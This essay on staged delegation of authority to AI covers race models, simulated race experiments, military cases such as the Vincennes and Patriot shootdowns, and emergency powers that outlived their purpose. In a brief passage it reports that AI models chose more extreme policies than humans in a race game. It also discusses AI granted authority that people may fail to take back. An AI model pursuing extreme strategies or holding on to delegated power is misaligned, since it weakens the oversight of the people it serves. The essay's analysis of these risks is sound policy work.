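The formulas differ when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. A leader with a competitor close behind therefore takes large risks. The chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 are as follows.

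| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

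These results depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that only the winner's precautions matter, so a careless loser does no harm. It also assumes that cutting safety always makes a team faster, and that each team chooses only once, so none can see a rival slow down and respond. I expect the findings on enmity to hold under most changes to the model, but the finding about information depends heavily on teams choosing only once.

 

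*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each see how far the other has got and can change speed at any moment, up to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm can race, or it can pace itself so that capability doesn't get ahead of safety.

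Whether the firms pace themselves or race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit and *β* the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. Between these cutoffs, both are stable. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

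Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with those values and a hazard of 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, even after catching up, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. It gets 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races, although both firms would be better off if both slowed down. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, which suggests that a race can continue even when the leader would lose very little by slowing down.

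Pacing is easier to sustain in this model when firms can see each other's progress, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model learn who is close behind but can't use that information to punish anyone. For a staged handover, this is an argument for letting rivals see whether a stage is still in force, and perhaps a weaker argument for publishing exactly how good the AI is.

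### Would one cautious firm slow the others?

In the original payoff table, a promise to wait achieves nothing, because the rival skips either way. Promises can achieve more in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In this model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, and each must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

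Splitting the same total resources among more firms pushes them towards speed over safety, which raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level, but firms keep racing above that level, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The ministries reason the same way about a single shared disaster.

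Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources may make firms safer, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk.

The finding about promises is that a firm can sometimes benefit from credibly committing to go slowly. If it convincingly invests more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. This is possible because firms choose how fast to go, while the ministries can only skip or wait. Whether the firm benefits depends partly on how much its competitors slow down.

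Gan (2026) estimates that size in a different model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In it, three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend the time to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent.

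If only one lab adopts the slow pace, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Rivals may even speed up in response to a small act of restraint if the prize for winning is small compared with what the labs would own anyway.

Gan also shows why the labs don't wait. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

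These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 75 per cent figure from the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to put half their computing power into research. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard. But it gives a reason to doubt that one company's restraint would achieve much, even if the company were sincere.

### Races between countries

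RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The paper then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Repetition often helps cooperation in such games because each side can threaten to punish the other later. Fudenberg and Koh rely on this kind of threat, and they think their results might apply to the United States and China. But since repetition makes the competition worse in RAND's model, it would be unwise to assume that two governments will learn restraint just by dealing with each other for years.

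*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the American and German nuclear programmes of 1942. In its model, all players end up equally reckless even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. A cautious government facing a reckless one would therefore gain little from its own caution.

Polborn also finds that additional players reduce recklessness once there are at least two. But the Chicago study, which Polborn co-authored, finds that more firms make a race riskier. Gan's results are also mixed. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. It seems that having any rival is dangerous in all of these models, and that the effect of a third or fourth competitor depends on details nobody has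 measured.

### What people do in simulated races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of this on 338 people. The participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last.

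The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048 versus *p* = 0.113).

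Unlike in the ministries' dilemma, players in this game earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, before counting the setback. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gave the same game to AI models, two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Some of the unsafe play may therefore have been sensible. The experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's risks than that a race makes them betray a shared interest.

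Role-playing games are richer and harder to interpret. *Intelligence Rising* usually has four teams representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours, and one of its creators, Ross Gruetzemacher, says in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that attempts to shorten it much further haven't worked. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

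In RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Each exercise begins with an acute crisis, and the players have to recommend a response.

These games can show which options experienced people choose under pressure and which they forget. But they are poor evidence of how often real governments would race, because the designers put the race or the crisis into the scenario, a moderator judges the consequences, and the players know that nobody will die. The games also lack a comparison group that plays the same roles without a race.

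### Is the race self-fulfilling?

Some people think that talk of a race is much of the problem. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives, especially international cooperation. It replies to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who holds that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. If the paper is right, the ministries have valued the contracts at 30 when they are worth 10, and both should wait.

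Competition can also cause too much waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's trial at the rival's expense. A ministry might reasonably wait for its neighbour to discover the faults that appear in winter.

In the self-fulfilling version of the argument, each side skips stages only because it expects the other to, so a minister who announces that the neighbours are racing may cause the race. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where racing and pacing are both stable, gives this idea a formal basis. The behaviour of the participants who copied an opponent's unsafe move is also consistent with it.

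The usual reply is that a rival's incentives don't disappear when people stop talking about them. This is correct in the original payoff table, because each ministry would skip stages even if it were certain the other would wait. Where beliefs do matter, one side still can't escape the race by changing only its own beliefs, as the leader's situation in Fudenberg and Koh's example shows.

Each side of this dispute can be right about different races. A minister could find out which kind of race the country is in by asking whether the ministry would still skip stages if it knew its rival would wait. If so, calmer language won't help, and the ministry needs a binding agreement or a smaller prize for winning. If not, credible reassurance might be enough, and alarming speeches about the rival could do damage.

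### Racing to delegate

Most of these models describe a race to build something. Giving authority to an AI that already exists is different, and not all of the differences make waiting harder.

In the Chicago study and in Gan's model, going faster takes money or computing power, so a limit on resources can change the race. But skipping a stage takes only a signature, so a cap on chips would not make it any harder for the minister to suspend the veto.

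The advantage of going first may also be smaller. A company that launches a product early can win customers who stay for years, but a country that lets AI run its grid a year early gets only a year of better dispatching over its neighbour, because a neighbour that follows gets the same benefit from then on. Unless there are contracts to win, the advantage could easily be below 18. It would be larger where authority lets one side act before the other can respond, as in financial trading or war.

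Unlike a launch, a handover may not be public. A rival whose dispatchers have stopped checking instructions can honestly report that its AI is still at stage two. A minister may also wrongly suspect that a rival has handed over authority, and skip a stage to match it.

Rivals may also fear what the other side will do with an AI that holds real power. This fear is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity than to the fear of losing a contract. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might reassure other countries, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the specifications for its AI systems. The paper concedes that current training methods sometimes fail to make AI behave as intended, and that countries can't yet reliably verify such claims about one another's systems.

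The models also keep the same players throughout. Once an AI has wide authority, it may choose the next move in the race, or at least write the advice the minister acts on. *Humans Are More Diverse* found that leading AI models followed more extreme policies than people did in the experimental race, so a race model fitted to human behaviour could be poor at predicting what happens after a handover.

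Authority can also go back to people, though these models mostly treat the AI's arrival as the end of the race. A quickly revocable grant cuts the expected loss from skipping to 6, so if both ministries make one, each ends at −6, better than the −12 each gets by waiting. But if the dispatchers later leave and the expected loss rises back to 30, the ministries face the original payoffs again when deciding whether to restore their vetoes. A ministry that restores its veto while its rival's AI stays in charge goes from −30 to −42, so each keeps its AI in place and waits for the other to move first.

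## What have armed forces done when they saw no time for human approval?

Acting before a rival can respond matters most in war, because an army that waits may lose the means to fight back, whereas the side that waits in the ministries' payoff table loses contracts. Armed forces therefore began moving authority down the chain of command, or into machines, long before anyone proposed a staged handover to AI. Their record is probably the closest precedent, although they mostly gave authority to junior people or to fairly simple automation.

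### Nuclear weapons without the president

In the 1950s, a Soviet attack might have killed the American president or cut his communications before he could give an order. Dwight Eisenhower therefore gave commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called predelegation. National Security Archive researchers found that he began in the mid-1950s with the air defence of American territory and soon came to support instructions that covered other kinds of attack. He issued a general authorisation in May 1957 and approved detailed instructions in late 1959.

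Under those instructions, a few top commanders could respond with nuclear weapons if an attack struck the United States and nobody could reach the president. They included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. A 1957 draft, summarised in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited them to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately. The version for the Atlantic commander, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, set a procedure for authenticating a nuclear attack and required him to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This was a sensible way to keep the decision reversible, but only for bombers, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

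By authorising nuclear use in advance, Eisenhower gave up the president's own judgement on the day, and he did so in secret. The National Security Archive published the first documentary proof only in March 1998, in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Later presidents kept versions of the instructions. It took nine years and two changes of president before Lyndon Johnson narrowed them in 1968, so that they no longer provided for a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

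No commander ever used it, so it did no direct harm, but that does not show the arrangement was safe. Even if the chance of an unauthorised or mistaken launch had been an appalling 10 per cent a year, the country would still have had a 39 per cent chance of getting through those nine years without one.

American air defence plans included the possible use of thousands of these weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). Air defence seems the most limited part of the scheme, since the weapons were for use against incoming bombers, but having so many could still create many opportunities for a mistake.

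### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radar and computers that could track many aircraft at once. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

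Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry contradicted much of what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The aircraft was climbing inside its air corridor at less than 500 miles an hour, though Crowe had said it was diving, outside the corridor and moving faster than that. Aegis had tracked it correctly. Pentagon sources quoted in Time's *Blaming men not machines* said that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the data and passed faulty information to the captain, Will Rogers.

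Rogers already had the authority to fire in self-defence that morning, so nobody suspended an approval step. The important change had come a year earlier, after an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then made it clear that captains need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. Crowe later explained, in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. In effect, he needed evidence that the aircraft was harmless before he would hold fire. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

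This is the same change of default as between stages two and three on the grid. It had some justification, since the attack on the *Stark* had shown the danger of waiting. But the crew of a civilian airliner can't easily show that their plane isn't a threat if they don't know anyone suspects it.

The treatment of the two captains also gave others a reason to fire early. The Navy relieved the *Stark*'s captain for failing to defend his ship, but the Pentagon cleared Rogers. The Defense Secretary also ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure, according to the endorsements attached to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Crowe recommended better displays so that a captain could see vital data without looking from screen to screen. Captains kept their authority to fire. In 1996 the United States agreed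 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

In this case the machine had the right answer and the human approval step introduced the error, although people who want a human in the loop often assume that the human will be the careful part of the system. More time or a better display might have helped, but another approval from someone equally frightened probably wouldn't have.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

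The Patriot is a ground-based system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on it since the late 1970s, describes its semi-automatic and automatic modes in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank. In automatic mode, it can fire at a target unless an operator intervenes.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Defense Secretary, called the system a "substantial success". Such success is easy to overlook because nobody holds an inquiry when a missile fails to hit a camp full of soldiers. The Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three crew, and mistakenly tracked another American fighter,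 which then bombed a radar. The Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at two out of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent.

The Tornado was returning from a mission on the night of 22 March. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence accident summary, the track met all the classification criteria, and the crew followed their rules of engagement and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

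Caplin (2004), a minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment had contributed. The battery's isolation was also a factor. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it was in "autonomous mode", which meant that it was cut off from other units, not that its software was choosing its own targets. Its communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew couldn't see what was happening in the wider airspace.

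MIT Technology Review quotes the Defense Science Board's finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought such a design would be needed for heavy missile attacks, but the attack in 2003 was light and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board's summary (Defense Science Board, 2005) compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 coalition sorties. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, an error rate that looks excellent in a test can be far too high. If the system wrongly marked only one sortie in 10,000 as an enemy missile, it would still produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

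An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that exercises in the region had already shown too few aircraft being positively identified. The simple rule about when to skip a stage assumed that engineers would repair any fault they found. The Army went to war without repairing this one, which suggests that completing a stage does very little good if failing it has no consequences.

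After three deaths, the Army's own reviewers wanted to take some authority back from the system. The briefing urged crews to operate it manually, and the Science Board recommended more operator control. But fully manual operation might have let some of those nine missiles through.

### How much authority does a short deadline justify?

A better answer is to treat ballistic missiles and aircraft differently. A ballistic missile falls along a path that no airliner can fly, and it carries no passengers. If the software mistakes debris for a missile, the main loss may be an expensive interceptor. Aircraft are harder to tell apart, and a mistake can kill people, so the case for firing without human approval is much weaker, even when there is equally little time.

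In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi missile about a mile away with its Phalanx gun, which can find and fire at targets automatically. At that distance the ship had only seconds left, so a second officer could probably have added little. The gun's short range also limited the harm it could do.

The Tornado shows how such a limit can fail. The authority to fire covered anti-radiation missiles, but the software's criteria for identifying them were loose enough to include an aircraft. The limit has to be something the machine can recognise, and someone has to test it against the things the machine is supposed to leave alone.

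Short deadlines therefore justify advance authority for the particular decision that can't wait, but they do much less to justify anything broader. On the grid, automatic relays already disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and it would be unreasonable to require a dispatcher to confirm it. Deciding which towns lose power for the next three days may also be urgent, but people usually have minutes or hours for it and can agree on priorities before the storm, so the relays' example doesn't justify leaving that decision to an AI.

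### American rules and the 2026 strategy

The American rule on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

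Pete Hegseth, the head of the renamed Department of War, signed a much broader strategy memorandum on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). It describes military AI as a race and instructs the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

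He also wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. A fault that occurs on average once in 200 days has only a 14 per cent chance of appearing in a 30-day trial. The developer will have tested the model, but not in the department's networks or on its missions. If a new model arrives every few months, each one starts with little track record.

Much of this concerns office work, where a bad model may only waste an afternoon. But one of the seven leading projects covers AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The memorandum applies the same judgement about speed to all seven projects, and the wartime approach has no end date. That judgement may well be right for some projects, but nobody can tell which ones from a general statement that *W* exceeds the expected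 loss.

The memorandum doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, though it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. Since the directive is policy and not statute, the board could arguably claim the power to waive parts of it. It is unclear whether that would override the deputy secretary's role.

Dario Amodei accepts part of the argument from competition. He has said that autonomous weapons may become necessary if adversaries field them first, although he wrote in February that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to run them. These views are compatible for now, but they would conflict if an adversary fielded such weapons while the models were still unreliable. A government would then feel the most pressure to skip the remaining tests.

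### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

An agreement with the adversary could reduce that pressure. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement that went beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that superintelligence makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would allow an automatic Patriot battery, which the first, taken literally, might rule out.

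China's account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. The longer Chinese text, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), has the same sentence and doesn't mention military decisions. Bessent may still be right, since leaders can agree on things that neither government writes down. But as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

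Even if Bessent's wording were signed, it would leave the hardest question open, because "involved" can mean almost anything. Rogers was involved when the *Vincennes* fired, and so were the soldiers who fired at the Tornado. A useful rule would have to specify what the person must be able to see, how long they must have to look at it, and whether they can refuse.

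## What happened to powers granted in past emergencies?

Eisenhower's secret permission to use nuclear weapons lasted nine years before Lyndon Johnson narrowed it. Other governments have granted emergency powers more openly, usually with a time limit and sometimes with a right to revoke them. The powers always went to a person or an office, so these cases are little evidence of how an AI would behave. They are better evidence of how governments behave when they grant such powers, and why they so often failed to take them back.

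### Rome's six-month dictators

The Roman Republic normally shared its highest authority between two consuls, who served for a year and could block each other. In a crisis, the Senate could ask a consul to name a dictator for a stated task, such as fighting a war or putting down unrest. No colleague could block the dictator, but he had to resign when the task was done or after six months, whichever came first. In the most famous story, set in 458 BC, Cincinnatus left his farm, rescued a trapped army and resigned about two weeks later. Livy wrote his account of this more than four centuries later, and much of it may be legend. But the Romans appointed dozens of dictators over the next 250 years, and historians know of none who held on to the office by force.

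A consul gained little personally by declaring an emergency, because he normally named someone else dictator, and the dictator couldn't extend his own term. The six-month limit also suited the wars of the time, which took place close to Rome and lasted a single season. The soldiers were farmers who wanted to go home. When wars moved overseas in the third century BC and began to last for years, six months was too short. The Senate came to rely on extending the terms of ordinary commanders instead, and the dictatorship went unused for 120 years after 202 BC.

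Sulla revived the Roman dictatorship in 82 BC, after capturing Rome with his own army. A new law made him dictator with no end date. He eventually resigned, but he had shown that a general could hold the office without its old six-month limit. Julius Caesar took the office for eleven days in 49 BC, for ten years in 46 and for life in 44. The six-month limit had worked while dictators depended on the city for their armies. It stopped working because soldiers had come to rely on their general for pay and land, which left the city dependent on its generals.

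### Article 48

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution let the president suspend civil liberties, call in the army and take other measures to restore public order, but the Reichstag, the elected chamber, could annul any of these measures by a simple majority. At first, the arrangement seemed to work. President Friedrich Ebert used the article 63 times in 1923 and 1924 to deal with economic dangers, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*, and ordinary parliamentary government then resumed.

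The Reichstag's check on emergency decrees broke down over a budget in July 1930. On 16 July, the Reichstag voted 256 to 193 against Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to cover the deficit, and he put a modified version into force by decree. Two days later, the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221, according to Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*. Brüning got President Paul von Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag, then issued the decree again with changes. In the election that followed, the Nazi Party went from 12 seats to 107.

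The Social Democrats had proposed the July annulment. In December, they voted against repealing a new set of decrees because repeal could have led to another dissolution, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*. Parliament still had the right to annul decrees, but using it had become too risky for its members. Historians' counts differ slightly, but emergency decrees rose from about 5 in 1930 to more than 40 in 1931 and about 60 in 1932, while the number of laws the Reichstag passed fell from 98 to 34 to 5.

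The Reichstag had more success with temporary powers in late 1923, when it passed two enabling acts that let the cabinet make law by decree. The historian Stibbe writes that the centrist parties had concluded from the war that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms was better than giving full powers to the army. The first act would lapse if the governing coalition changed, which happened within three weeks. The second expired on a fixed date after ten weeks. Hitler's Enabling Act of March 1933 also had an end date, in April 1937, but by then the Reichstag contained only deputies from his own list, and it renewed the act. An expiry date gives little protection if those who hold the power can use it to replace the people who vote on renewal.

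### Emergencies that renew every year

By the early 1970s, the United States was in four national emergencies. Presidents had declared them over the banking crisis of 1933, the Korean War, a postal strike and the balance of payments. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) suggests that most members of Congress hadn't known about all four until a Senate committee looked into them. Each declaration activated a collection of standby laws, and the government was using the Korean War declaration to fight in Vietnam.

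Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, an emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end one sooner by a simple majority in both chambers, without the president's signature. Each chamber would meet every six months to consider doing so.

The Supreme Court removed the simple-majority route in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, it ruled that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation. Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019, both chambers voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. The first vote would have ended it under the 1976 rule, but Trump vetoed both resolutions.

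Congress has mostly neglected the six-monthly reviews. A Senate committee held two in 1979 and 1980, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found no public record of another discussion until 2005 or 2006. Members have introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency. The only one that became law ended the COVID-19 emergency on 10 April 2023, but Joe Biden had announced that he would end it on 11 May.

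The remaining check is annual expiry, which a president can avoid by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Of these, 47 had been declared or renewed in the previous twelve months, and for ten more the list gives neither a renewal nor an end. The oldest dates from November 1979 and concerns Iranian government property. In 2014, Barack Obama ended the substantive provisions of an Iraq emergency but left the emergency in place, and presidents have kept renewing it. In September, Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026), he said little more in his notice than that the terrorist threat continues.

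Most of the 47 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, and Congress would probably approve many of them if asked, so the total makes the problem look worse than it is. The newer domestic emergencies are harder to defend. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes an energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office, on the ground that the country produced too little energy. Agencies have used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, while the administration blocked wind projects that would have added to the supply. A declaration also unlocks nearly a hundred statutory powers that have no other condition.

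Courts can still limit what a president does with a declaration. In February, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency authority. He ended them, but the Brennan Center's list shows that a month later he renewed the trade emergency they were based on. In August, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) declared a new emergency over the electricity grid. Trump had declared one on the same subject in 2020, and nobody formally ended or renewed it.

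A bill now before Congress would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to keep it (Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval*, 2026). On the imaginary power grid, this would be like moving back from the veto stage to the approval stage.

### France, 2015 to 2017

France already has a rule of this kind, under which a government can maintain a state of emergency for only twelve days without a vote in parliament. After attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, the government used a 1955 law from the Algerian war that let officials order house searches and confine people to their homes without first asking a judge.

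The French parliament extended the emergency six times. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande said it would end later that month. That evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months. The powers were already in force and had not prevented the attack, but no minister wanted to let them lapse and then have to answer for the next one.

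The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed an act that put weaker versions of its main powers into ordinary law. A judge now had to approve each search in advance, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. The act set these powers to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them once, then made them permanent in July 2021.

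France took back most of the emergency powers it had granted, and the judges' role in searches was a real improvement on the emergency rules. But some of the temporary powers became permanent in less than six years, with a vote at every step.

### Which powers lapsed?

Many emergency laws contain a sunset clause, but the clauses differ in who has to act to keep the power alive.

| Power | If nobody acts | Who can extend it | What happened |
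|---|---|---|---|
| American emergency of 1950 | Continues | Nobody needs to | In use for Vietnam two decades later |
| American emergencies since 1976 | Ends after a year | The president, by notice | At least 47 in force in June 2026 |
| German enabling acts, 1923 | Ends | Parliament | Both ended within ten weeks |
| American wage and price controls, 1970 | Ends | Congress | Expired in 1974 |
| Patriot Act surveillance powers, 2001 | Ends | Congress | 14 of 16 became permanent |
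| French emergency, 2015 | Ends | Parliament | Ended after two years, with parts kept |

A sunset clause does very little if the person who holds the power can also renew it. Requiring a vote helps, but legislatures often vote to renew. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 had a six-month limit, but successive versions lasted more than 25 years until a permanent law replaced them.

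The wage and price controls expired partly because they hurt people who could complain. By 1974, both businesses and trade unions wanted them gone. Surveillance powers mostly affect people who don't know they are being watched or who have few political allies, and legislators expect to be blamed for any attack that follows a repeal.

Some powers also ended because the crisis had a recognisable end, though usually after a delay. Woodrow Wilson declared an emergency over shipping in February 1917, and Congress ended it in March 1921, more than two years after the armistice. Harry Truman ended the emergencies of the Second World War in 1952, and Congress kept selected powers in force until August 1953. Congress had no similar moment at which it could say that terrorism or drug trafficking was over.

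Other powers were narrow, or their holder stopped wanting them. After Hurricane Katrina in September 2005, Bush suspended wage rules for federal construction work in the damaged area. He restored them within two months, after a congressman introduced a resolution to force a vote. Barack Obama declared a swine flu emergency in 2009. There is no record that it was renewed, so it presumably lapsed after a year, as Congress intended in the 1976 act.

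These are a few cases from a few countries, so they can't show which safeguard matters most. They do suggest that the ministry should be suspicious of an emergency exemption that ends only when "the threat" has passed. An exemption that lasts "until engineers have repaired the northern line" would be much better, because anyone can check whether the line works.

### Do emergencies damage democracies?

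Historians tend to write about the emergencies that went badly, but there have been many others. At least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014 (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*). During the pandemic, half of the governments with emergency provisions in their constitutions used them (Bjørnskov, *State of Emergency*).

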